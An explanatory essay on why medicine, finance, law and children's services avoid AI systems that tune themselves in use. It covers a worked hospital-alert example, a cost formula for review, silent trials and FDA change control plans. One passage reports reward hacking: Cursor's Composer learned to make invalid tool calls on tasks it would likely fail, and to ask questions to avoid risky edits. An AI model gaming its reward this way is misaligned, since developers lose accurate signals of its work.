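# Why medicine, finance, law and children's services avoid letting AI systems tune themselves online

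## What it means for a deployed AI system to tune itself

An AI system tunes itself online when it changes its own behaviour during use, based on data from that use, without a person approving each change. The change can be as small as moving the threshold above which an alarm sounds, or it can alter the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In offline tuning, engineers prepare and test a change away from live use and release it only after someone has approved it. Between releases, users have a fixed version, which regulators often call "locked".

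Recommendation feeds and online advertising systems have long tuned themselves. Hospitals, lenders, law firms, courts and makers of children's services mostly avoid using systems that do this, and researchers disagree about whether they are right to avoid them.

### One alert, tuned two ways

A hospital's software might give every inpatient a risk score from 0 to 100 and alert a nurse when the score reaches 60. In this invented example, the hospital has 1,000 patients in a typical week, and 40 of them deteriorate. The software sends alerts for 200 patients, including 30 of those 40. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, is therefore 75%, but only 15% of its alerts are right. The nurses complain about the 170 false alerts.

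Now suppose the software follows a rule that raises the threshold by two points after any week in which fewer than 20% of alerts were right. The threshold goes to 62. In the second week the alert fires 150 times and is right 27 times, or 18%, so the threshold goes to 64. In the third week it fires 115 times and is right 23 times, exactly 20%, so the threshold stays at 64. The tuning has met the rule's target, but sensitivity has dropped to 57.5%, and the alert now misses 17 deteriorating patients a week, up from 10. That might be a good trade if the nurses had begun to ignore their pagers, but nobody at the hospital decided to make it.

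Offline, the same rule produces the same proposal, but the live threshold stays at 60. A team tests 62 and 64 on old records, compares the loss of sensitivity with the drop in false alarms, and takes both figures to the clinician responsible for the alert. If she accepts 62, the hospital releases it as a new version and keeps the old one in case it needs to switch back (a rollback). This process is slower than online tuning. If the patients have changed and 60 is now too high, an online rule that could also lower the threshold would start to correct it within a week. A committee might take months, and the alert would keep missing patients until the committee met.

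*AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that developers improve AI agents offline. Agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The guidance advises developers to collect feedback on each action, task and session, and to score the agent regularly against reference answers. When the scores fall, developers test new prompts offline and roll out the best one gradually. The guidance warns against unvalidated changes at runtime, because noisy feedback can make an agent behave worse. It gives no measurements to support this engineering advice, and AWS sells the evaluation service it recommends.

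A system can give different answers on different days without having tuned itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, gives the example of a thermostat, which responds to every change in temperature by following a rule that may never change. A language model likewise adjusts to the instructions and examples in a conversation while its weights stay the same, although the software around the model may store what it picks up there.

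### The parts that can change

An update is any change that can alter a system's outputs, and retraining is only one way to make one. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides an agent into its model, memory, tools and workflow, and finds methods for changing each of them automatically. For the products that hospitals, banks, law firms and schools buy, the main parts are these:

- The weights. Retraining on new cases changes how the model treats every later case, often in ways that nobody can predict by inspecting the numbers.
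- The thresholds. The model stays the same and the cut-off for acting on its score moves, as in the hospital.
- The prompts, meaning the standing instructions that a language model receives with every query. Software can rewrite these too: *ReCreate* (2026) reviews methods that refine a prompt by using a model's own critiques and edits.
- The stored memory, which carries notes from one session to the next. Some agents decide for themselves what to store, revise and discard.
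- The retrieved documents. Many systems search a collection of guidelines, judgments or bank policies and put what they find in front of the model, so adding or deleting a document changes the answers.
- The hosted model. A product built on another company's model sends its queries to that company's servers, and the company can replace what runs there.

A supplier can freeze a product's weights, thresholds and prompts and call it fixed in good faith, but its behaviour can still change. Without any change to the model, a clinical assistant that stores a doctor's correction on Monday may handle a similar patient differently on Tuesday, and a legal research tool answers differently once a new judgment enters its collection.

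Buyers have a harder time noticing when the vendor replaces the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offer version-specific names, but only two publish a list showing which dated version a general name currently points to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the general name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Buyers can ask for a dated version instead, and five of the nine companies document how. Even then, the vendor may change the parts around the model, such as its safety filters or the routing that decides which model handles a query.

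None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their queries was the one in the published safety tests. One rater scored the companies, and a co-author audited the evidence. The study covers only public material, so a hospital with a negotiated contract may know more than these figures suggest. The obstacle does not seem to be technical, since Abraham and Bucknall found that one hosting company, Replicate, labels each deployed model with a fingerprint computed from its contents and keeps old versions available.

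A vendor's replacement is not self-tuning, because people at the vendor decided on it. But the hospital is in much the same position, because its alert behaves differently and nobody on its staff agreed to the change.

### Speed, approval and the score

AI systems can vary separately in how often they change, who approves the changes, and what score drives them, but people arguing about self-tuning tend to treat these as one thing.

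Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Their paper, *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), distinguishes three kinds of model by how often they change. A locked model, in the definition the paper uses, "does not change with use". A continually learning model updates with each new sample or task in a stream of incoming data. An adaptive model falls between the two and changes in distinct steps, typically after a known change in its inputs, a fall in performance, a build-up of new data or an advance in technology. Testers can compare the new version with the old at each step. The paper describes this as a potential middle ground, because a locked model may lose accuracy as a clinic changes and a continually learning one may develop behaviour that nobody has evaluated.

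Those terms don't specify who, if anyone, approves an update. A hospital's software could install a new version every quarter without human review, or a doctor could approve a new threshold every morning. An acceptance test is a middle option, in which people approve a fixed rule once, in advance, and software applies it to determine whether each proposed update may replace the current version.

The score a system is tuned to improve is a separate choice from how often it updates and whether anyone approves the changes. The hospital's rule was set to increase the share of alerts that were right, so it raised the threshold. Had it been set to reach a sensitivity of 80%, the same weekly process, still without approval, would have lowered the threshold and paged the nurses more often. Most such scores are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the outcome that matters. They may come from patient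 records, users' clicks, or an AI judge, a model that grades another system's outputs against stated criteria. A committee that meets twice a year can approve a long run of updates that all optimize for a poor proxy.

### Code completion, retrained within hours

The AI code editor Cursor already learns from its users in this way. It became Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The developer's accounts of the training predate the new name, so they are evidence of how Cursor worked and may not describe Grok Build in every detail.

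Cursor's Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, put the traffic at more than 400 million requests a day. Each acceptance or rejection feeds reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In the simplified version that they give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

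0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Two numbers in the reward thus settle how likely acceptance must be before the model interrupts someone. The reward in actual use is more complicated and takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things. The model that came out of this training made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher.

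Releasing a new set of weights and collecting the data for the next step took between an hour and a half and two hours. The cycle is short because the method requires examples produced by the model it is improving. Every update makes the existing data stale, so the developer has to release the new model to users to collect more.

Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, ran on a similar loop. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they released a new version as often as every five hours, using users' responses as the training signal. In a comparison between versions, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Each candidate went through automatic tests before release. The post mentions no human sign-off for individual versions, so Composer meets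 the definition of online self-tuning or comes very close.

The training also taught Composer two unintended habits. Composer acts on a user's files through commands known as tool calls, and the developers at first discarded examples with invalid calls. An invalid call therefore carried no penalty, and Composer learned to make one on tasks it would probably fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The developers detected this second habit through monitoring, and they changed the reward in both cases.

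Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with with real users than in simulated tasks. That is plausible for code, because Composer usually got feedback within an hour from the person its mistake had annoyed. Their evidence covers only the tricks they noticed. An accepted suggestion can put a bug into working software, but a programmer can dismiss most bad ones with a keystroke.

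### Who pays for a mistake

In medicine, software helps decide who gets a scan, which image a radiologist reads first, what dose a patient receives and when a nurse comes to the bed. Errors harm the patient, sometimes irreversibly, and a missed case may go unnoticed for months. Self-tuning in medicine is still largely a plan. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) want medical agents to improve through their own work in the clinic, but call this "an aspirational frontier rather than a solved capability".

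Banks and other lenders use models to decide who gets credit, set interest rates, flag fraud and place trades. A lender loses money on a bad loan and will find out about it. When it wrongly refuses an applicant, that person loses the chance of a house or a business, and the lender may never learn that they would have repaid. Trading losses fall first on the firm and its clients but can spread to other firms within minutes.

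In legal work, a professional is supposed to check the software's output before it can cause harm. Lawyers use AI to search case law, review documents and draft filings, and some courts use risk scores in decisions about bail or sentencing. If a lawyer files a false citation, the judge may penalize the lawyer, and the client may lose the case. A defendant whose risk score is too high may be jailed until trial.

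Services for children include tutoring programs, chatbots, video feeds, and the tools that some child-protection agencies use to rank reports of abuse. The decisions involved range from which exercise a child does next to whether a social worker visits. Errors in these decisions fall on children, who have little power to refuse the service or complain about it. Some of the harm, such as a bad habit or a gap in schooling, builds up too slowly to show up in a weekly score.

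### Four positions

Supporters of fixed versions want a deployed system to stay unchanged until people have tested and released a new version, because a bad automatic change can do more damage than a delay to a good one. Supporters of advance approval would let a system change within limits a regulator has already accepted, as the FDA's predetermined change control plans allow for medical devices. Supporters of learning in use think a closely monitored system should keep learning from its own cases, because patients, markets and language change whether or not the model does. Supporters of limits on optimisation care most about what a system is tuned to achieve. They would bar some scores, such as the time a child spends in an app, from driving any tuning, regardless of how slow it is or who approves it.

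## The case for fixed versions: a bad automatic change can cost more than a delayed good one

Supporters of fixed versions can accept that most automatic updates are improvements and still object to them, because the harm from a bad update can outweigh the gain from a good one. A good update usually makes a system slightly better for many people, while a bad one can injure someone, and the system repeats the mistake in every similar case until somebody notices.

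In the invented hospital, two weeks of automatic tuning spared the nurses 78 false alerts a week, but the software missed seven more deteriorating patients a week. The time saved was a few minutes here and there across the whole nursing staff, while the harm fell on seven people, some of whom could die. The benefit and harm cancel out only if missing a deteriorating patient is about as bad as sending eleven false alerts, and it seems far worse than that.

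An automatic update can change the handling of every patient at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. A doctor with a bad habit harms her own patients, and colleagues may notice that theirs do better. One reason AWS gives for testing changes offline is that a bad automatic update reaches "the entire production fleet". Rollback can restore the old software in minutes, but it doesn't undo the harm to a patient who has already gone without treatment. When review delays a good update by a month, patients miss a month of its benefit but receive it from then on.

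### When waiting pays

A short calculation shows how large the harm must be for review to be worth the wait. Let *p* be the chance that an update is good. A good update brings a gain of *g* per day, and review would hold it back for *w* days, so immediate release gains *p·g·w* on average. A bad update does harm *h* per day for the *d* days until someone detects and withdraws it. Review catches a share *c* of bad updates. The rest get through anyway and do the same harm later, so review prevents an average harm of (1 − *p*)·*c·h·d*. Releasing without review is better when

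*p·g·w* > (1 − *p*)·*c·h·d*.

Suppose an update has an 80% chance of being good, in which case it brings one unit of gain a day. Review takes 30 days and catches every bad update, while a bad update released without review runs for ten days. Skipping review then brings an expected gain of 0.8 × 30 = 24 units. If a bad update does 20 units of harm a day, the expected harm is 0.2 × 20 × 10 = 40 units, so review is better even though the update is probably good. If a bad update does only one unit of harm a day, the expected harm is 2 units and automatic release is better. The two options break even when a bad update does 12 units of harm a day.

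With harm at 20 units a day, any one of these changes would make immediate release the better choice: the chance of success rises above 87%, the review takes longer than 50 days, a bad update is detected within six days, or reviewers catch fewer than 60% of bad updates.

The same calculation explains why Cursor could retrain its code completion within hours. The harm from a bad suggestion is usually about as large as the benefit from a good one, and the next version always came soon.

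### How often updates fail, and how long failures last

The longest public record of *p* comes from companies that test changes to their websites in controlled experiments. *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021), a post by the online clothing retailer Stitch Fix, collects their figures. At Microsoft, about a third of ideas had positive results, a third had no effect and a third had negative results. At Booking.com, nine in ten failed to improve the chosen measures. With Microsoft's rates and the other values from the example, review is worthwhile if a bad update does more than three times as much harm per day as a good update does good. But these were people's ideas for improving a business, and retraining a model on fresh data may succeed more often.

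Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, studied models that detect attacks on computer networks. In thirteen replays of real traffic in time order, installing every retrained model never did worse overall than keeping the original. In controlled tests, checking the new model against the old one before installing it helped when the new model was trained on much less data, but brought no average benefit when the two were trained on similar amounts.

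This is serious evidence against routine review, but the replays compared constant updating with no updating, while the dispute in medicine is mostly about whether to update now or a month later. The researchers also scored the models on balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on attacks and on harmless traffic, so a single disastrous miss may barely lower the score.

A hospital can overlook a change in its software for years. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues traced four faults in the alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, none of them caused by self-tuning. One alert, which prompted doctors to test two-year-olds for lead, failed for 850 days after someone added two conditions to its rule, apparently by mistake. Another should have prompted yearly thyroid tests for patients taking the heart drug amiodarone.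 In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed and nobody updated the rule, so the alert failed for new patients until February 2013, when one of the researchers happened to demonstrate it to colleagues.

When a different fault made an alert for heart patients go off too often, users began complaining almost at once, and the hospital fixed it in 19 days. Staff notice when an alert wrongly interrupts them, but they can't easily notice when one fails to appear, and the invented hospital's rule would have caused that second kind of fault. If a bad update lasts 850 days, review is worth the delay in the worked example even when the daily harm is only a seventh of the daily gain.

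Regulated AI devices can also stay on the market for a long time before they are recalled. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed 903 devices and found that 43 were recalled, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. That figure overstates *d* where a device reached hospitals long after authorisation or the fault arose later.

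### Costs outside the formula

The formula omits the cost of review. In the example with 20 units of daily harm, review prevents 40 units of harm and gives up 24 units of gain, so it is worthwhile only if the reviewers' time costs less than 16 units. A small clinic that has to hire a statistician for each change could easily spend more than that.

The formula also uses averages, so a team that estimates *h* from a few typical updates may get it badly wrong. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) tested this on language models that update their weights as they read. Two identical copies read the same passage, but only one kept the resulting updates. Both then predicted the same real text. For passages late in a loop of self-generated text, keeping the updates raised prediction error by a median of 0.006 nats (a unit of error) but a mean of 0.75. Twelve of the 72 late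 comparisons showed increases above 0.5, all from the same four of 24 source texts, so most of the updates a tester might have sampled would have looked harmless.

Even in a correct average, a death counts the same as many small inconveniences that add up to the same total. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes that hospitals borrow a measure from finance, the expected harm among the worst 5% of failures. In a simulated year of use, a model's ability to rank patients by risk stayed steady while this measure rose from 0.08 to 0.28. The simulation is highly simplified, but it shows how a standard accuracy score can fail to reflect a growing danger to a few patients. A hospital that thinks irreversible harm deserves extra weight can raise *h*, but no formula determines by how much.

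Harm to many people at once is worse than the same harm spread over a year, because the victims compete for the same help. A hospital whose system fails can send some of its patients to neighbouring hospitals, but not if their systems fail at the same time. Fast detection gives limited protection. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company reverted the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour after a faulty software release.

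An update can be correct and still hurt people who have adapted to the old version. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Screven, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with software that doses insulin for people with diabetes. If the software underestimates the effect of insulin, users compensate by lowering a sensitivity setting. Once engineers fix the error, the same setting causes an overdose.

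The team rewriting Trio, an open-source insulin dosing system, corrected errors in its count of the insulin still active in the body, because every later decision depends on that number. They deliberately kept most of the known bugs in its estimates, such as how sensitive a user currently is to insulin, and proposed to correct them gradually. They then ran the old and new versions on 30 virtual patients, with settings adjusted to suit the old one. Both versions kept blood sugar in the target range 84.9% of the time. The feared harm did not appear in that simulation, but the team had left out most of the changes most likely to cause it.

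### The offline loop, step by step

Engineers who keep versions fixed still improve their systems offline, following a rule that AWS states as "validated before deployed, not modified at runtime". The steps in this process catch more of the bad updates or limit the harm from those that get through, but they take time.

The loop starts with the hospital's log of every risk score, the software version that produced it and what later happened to the patient. The log has to include scores too low to trigger an alert, or nobody can count the missed cases. Someone then diagnoses the problem. False alerts might rise because the patients have changed or because a laboratory has started reporting in different units, and a new alert threshold would not correct the units.

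Next, the team proposes a specific change and writes down what the change should improve. Microsoft's *How to test agent experience changes without shipping them* (2026) advises developers to treat each idea as a hypothesis, because obvious changes to software built on language models often have surprising results.

Testing uses withheld records, which played no part in preparing the change, and should cover what already worked as well as the problem at hand. AWS's *Prompt, agent, and model lifecycle management* describes a support assistant whose prompt accidentally loses the instruction to escalate unresolved problems. Requests for help then disappear, and nobody notices until users complain. A repair can do similar damage. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), replay tests rejected 383 rules that agents had written for themselves. Of these,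 211 had helped with the failure that prompted them but made something else worse.

Approval comes after the automatic tests, so reviewers don't spend time on changes that failed them. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends three tiers of approval. Minor wording changes need only the automatic tests, without human approval. New tools and structural changes to a prompt also need a colleague's review. A new model, weaker safety limits or greater autonomy needs sign-off from both a technical lead and a business owner. Deciding which changes are minor is the weak point, because an edit that drops one sentence about escalation could easily look minor.

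The approved version then runs silently beside the old one, receiving live cases while nobody acts on its outputs. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery for an obstruction. On withheld images, its AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, was 0.90. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys from new patients, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, because it classed every kidney as obstructed.

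The researchers first suspected that the new patients were younger and had more obstructions on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was that the model had been trained on processed JPEGs, while the new images were PNGs. After the researchers converted the new images, the score rose to 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. Withheld cases from the original collection could not have exposed the fault, because they had the same file format as the training images.

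*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a similar silent start in Britain's National Health Service, in line with guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. However, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running such trials, so hospitals decide for themselves how long a trial should last and what counts as a pass.

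A silent run shows what the new version would have done, but not how patients or doctors would have responded. To address this, Screven and colleagues compared the old and new insulin software on 736,480 silent runs from eight users, then simulated the 24 hours after the largest disagreements. In one simulated case, which an engineer would have been unlikely to predict from reading the code, a difference of less than 1 mg/dL in a single blood-sugar calculation led the two versions to forecast levels of 140 and 223 mg/dL, and the old version gave a larger dose.

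After the silent run, the team releases the update to a few users. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* suggests starting with 5–10% of traffic. CrowdStrike skipped this step with its faulty update. One of its planned remedies is a gradual rollout that starts with a small group.

A small release can change the result of the formula. Suppose the team in the worked example skips the month of review, gives the update to 5% of users and watches for ten days. The expected harm falls from 40 to 2. The other 95% of users wait ten days for a good update, which adds a loss of 7.6. The total of 9.6 is well below the loss of 24 from the committee's month of review, so in this example a small automatic release is the better choice.

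It does so only if ten days is still long enough to detect the harm. In the invented hospital, 5% of patients would include about two deteriorating patients a week. With a standard statistical test, the team needs about 50 such patients for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 75% to 57.5%. The whole hospital has that many in just over a week, but a 5% sample would take about six months to include them. Small releases therefore suit products with huge traffic and quick feedback. Rare, serious events in medicine give a team much less data, which is one of the better reasons for having people review changes before release.

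Teams keep monitoring the system after the full release, with a rollback ready. AWS advises them to roll back to a version they have deliberately marked as good, because the previous version may be only an hour old and untested. It sets a target of under five minutes for the rollback and recommends rehearsing it every quarter. AWS rates the risk of lacking these arrangements as high, compared with medium for lacking its offline improvement cycle.

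All this rests mainly on engineering judgement. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice. A hospital that adopts the full loop has good reasons for each step but few measurements of the loop's overall effect.

### Objections to the argument

Critics of fixed versions point out that delay harms people too. They dispute the values of *g* and *w*, because the gain from an update may be large and real committees may take far longer than 30 days. If the current version is failing badly, a good replacement might gain five units a day. Waiting a month would then lose 120 units, three times the harm that review prevents. Chakraborty wants hospitals to track this loss as "regret", the accumulated difference between the decisions a system led to and the best ones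 in hindsight. The amiodarone alert is also evidence against fixed versions. It failed because its rule stayed the same while the drug's code changed, and models can also become less accurate as their surroundings change.

This is a strong objection to slow review but a weaker one to review itself, because a hospital can keep a faster route for urgent fixes. Cutting the wait from 30 days to ten reduces the loss from delay in the original example from 24 to 8. AWS also warns that staff bypass heavy procedures in emergencies, so slow approval may leave the riskiest changes with the least scrutiny.

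Others doubt that reviewers catch much, so they disagree about *c*. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 182 recall events affecting 60 of 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA. Of those events, 43% came within a year of clearance, which suggests that the FDA's review may overlook early failures. Most of the devices had gone through a procedure that does not require testing on new patients, so a stricter review might have caught more faults. Neither this study nor the one by Ren and colleagues can give a value for *c*, because recalls include only the faults that got through, and nobody knows how many the FDA stopped.

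Reviewers can also rely too heavily on a test that has worked before. CrowdStrike's faulty update passed a buggy automatic validator. The company released it partly because it trusted the validator and partly because earlier updates of the same type had gone well. If a hospital's reviewers caught only half of bad updates, review in the worked example would prevent 20 units of harm but cause 24, and the hospital would do better to release updates at once or improve the review.

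The hardest objection to answer is that a preference for the status quo can look like caution. Reviewers may set *p* too low and *h* too high because they expect blame for a bad release and none for a missed improvement. They may also reject good updates, a mistake the formula leaves out. Suppose they wrongly reject one good update in ten, and each would have brought its gain for a year. In the worked example, this loses another 0.8 × 0.1 × 335 = 26.8 units of benefit, counting only 335 days because the 30-day wait is already in the total. Review then loses 50.8 units of benefit and prevents 40 units of harm, so automatic release does better even when a bad update does 20 times as much daily harm as a good one does good.

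A committee deciding whether to approve a new version can imagine that it is already in use and ask whether, on the same evidence, they would approve a return to the old one. If they would refuse both changes, they may be favouring a version just because it is installed. Refusing both can still be reasonable when people have adapted to the version they have, as insulin users do.

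## The case for approving changes in advance: medical devices and the EU AI Act

When a manufacturer improves a medical device, patients may have to wait for a regulator's review as well as the hospital's. Supporters of advance approval want the regulator to do most of its review once, before the device goes on sale. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and the test that each must pass. If the regulator accepts the list, a later change that passes its test needs no new application.

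### Approving a device that will change

US medical device law is designed for products that stay much the same after the FDA examines them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency evaluates a device at one point in time, and a manufacturer that later makes a significant change generally has to apply again. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 AI device authorisations up to June 2026, 96% of which were 510(k) clearances.

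If a device retrained itself every week, the FDA would not have examined the version in use after the first retraining, and the published test results would apply only to the earlier version. The FDA could require an application for every retraining, but manufacturers would then have good reason to retrain rarely or never.

In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed letting a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with its device, setting out what it would later change and how it would assess each change. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to around 2020. Congress did not provide for them until December 2022, when it added section 515C to the device statute. That section lets a manufacturer make a change without a new application if the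 change follows a plan that the FDA has already approved or cleared.

In December 2024, the FDA issued detailed guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which it reissued in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the current version still covers what a plan should contain, how the FDA reviews it and which changes require a new application. The guidance makes recommendations and, unlike the statute, is not binding. FDA officials stressed in a January 2025 webinar that the plans are optional, so a manufacturer can still apply for each significant change separately.

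### One plan, from proposal to update

One hypothetical device in the FDA's December 2024 text monitors patients in intensive care. Its AI model reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects the onset of physiological instability. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing many more real emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original device detects 90% of episodes and the manufacturer proposes to accept a drop in that rate of less than three percentage points.

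The first of a plan's three parts, the description of modifications, states what will change, why, and what performance the manufacturer expects. For the monitor, the change is retraining on the same kinds of signal from the same kinds of patient. The goal is to reduce false alarms while keeping any loss of sensitivity within the three-point limit. The FDA recommends including only a few changes, each specific enough to test, so a promise to "improve the algorithm" would be too vague to help a reviewer.

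The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make and check each change, under four headings:

- Data management covers where new recordings will come from, who decides which episodes were real, and how the manufacturer will keep the test records away from the engineers who train the model.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what sets off a retraining. The trigger might be a certain amount of new data, or drift, a change over time in the data or in how inputs relate to outcomes that alters the model's performance.
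- Performance evaluation covers the measures, the statistical tests and the pass mark. The manufacturer compares the new model with both the original device and the latest version, which makes it harder for small losses to accumulate unnoticed.
- Update procedures cover installation, notices to users, monitoring after release and, where it applies, rollback.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. A monitor that sounds fewer alarms may miss more emergencies, so the manufacturer has to identify that risk and show which test in the protocol controls it.

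The FDA reviews the plan with the device and authorises both. The manufacturer then gathers data, retrains the model and tests it on, say, 1,000 episodes of instability. The original device detects 900 of them. The new model catches 20 that the original missed but misses 27 that the original caught, so it detects 893. Sensitivity has dropped by 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 0.6. Even a loss of 2.0 points is within the limit, so the new model passes the non-inferiority test. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, documents the change in its own quality system and releases the new version without applying to the FDA again.

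Whether an update passes depends heavily on the size of the test. With 100 episodes and the same rates, the interval would extend to a loss of about five points. The same update would then fail because there was too little evidence, and the manufacturer would have to keep the old version.

When an update fails its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't install the update. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Installing the update anyway would probably require a new application. Selling a device that departs from its plan can also make it legally "adulterated and misbranded", which exposes the manufacturer to product seizure or a court order.

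A plan like this would have stopped the automatic tuning in the invented hospital, because it would have limited the loss of sensitivity.

In the FDA's second scenario for the monitor, the retrained model is no better at detecting instability, but the manufacturer discovers that it can now predict instability before it begins. To add prediction to the device's approved uses, the manufacturer needs a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Earlier warning might help patients more than any reduction in false alarms, but nobody had thought of it when the FDA reviewed the plan.

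### Automatic and local changes

Manufacturers must state in the plan whether each change will be made manually or automatically. A change is manual if a person contributes to, reviews or decides on it, and automatic if software makes it without that human involvement. The FDA also calls automatic changes "continuous learning". The agency is willing to consider plans for them, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit the changes the software may make.

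US regulation therefore doesn't prohibit online self-tuning in medical devices. Under an automatic plan, a device would tune itself within limits that people had approved once. Under a manual plan, the manufacturer tunes the device offline but doesn't have to submit a new application to the FDA. The article *Predetermined Change Control Plans* doesn't clearly distinguish the two. It presents the plans as a way to exploit continuous learning and describes AI models as evolving as they encounter new data, but a model does this only if its manufacturer builds it to.

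Changes can also be global, where every device gets the same update, or local, where a device adapts to a hospital or even a patient. Local changes appeal most where hospitals differ, but there is less evidence for each one. A manufacturer that pools 1,000 episodes from many hospitals can show that the retrained monitor is safe enough, but 100 episodes from a single hospital are too few to show this. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain which local conditions justify a local change and to reflect site-specific versions in the labelling.

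A plan can't include changes that would alter the device's intended use or, for a device cleared through 510(k), make it no longer substantially equivalent to the older device with which the FDA compared it. The FDA also expects most changes to the approved uses to be too hard to judge in advance. It is more open to retraining on new data, support for another manufacturer's scanner, and some new inputs, such as the patient's age. A change to the plan itself generally needs a new application. A competitor that uses the device as the comparison for its own 510(k) has to use the version that existed before the planned changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed device in a new application.

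In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, published joint principles for plans for approving device changes in advance. Under these principles, planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes. Plans should also be based on risk and evidence, keep users informed and cover the whole life of the device.

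### Few devices have a plan

Manufacturers have been slow to use the option. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

Other counts are hard to reconcile with this one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) from 2024 alone, including 15 in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026, but 22 of those dated from 2025. That leaves 12 for all other years, fewer than the 15 the first paper counted in 2024. Inconsistent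 FDA records may explain part of the disagreement. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's public database conflicted with the device's own summary, and the researchers had to decide by hand. In all three counts, a clear minority of devices had a plan.

None of the counts identifies a device whose plan allows it to learn automatically in use. *AEGIS*, a paper that proposes a system for overseeing changes to medical AI, describes marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation. Manufacturers may also leave their plans unused, so an authorised plan doesn't show that they have changed anything. The FDA's willingness to consider continuous learning is therefore not evidence that any patient has been treated with a device that learns continuously.

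Such a device would be hard to identify from the public summaries. In the radiology review, summaries averaged 5 out of 8 for completeness. None described continuous monitoring of performance or how much drift would prompt retraining, so a hospital can learn from such a summary that a device may change, but not what will cause it to change.

### What one planned update achieved

The FDA authorised Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans, with a change plan, and it is a rare case with published results. It helps doctors tell idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from more than 200 similar conditions. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (2026) describes the second version. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues wrote the paper, and some of them are from the company that makes Fibresolve.

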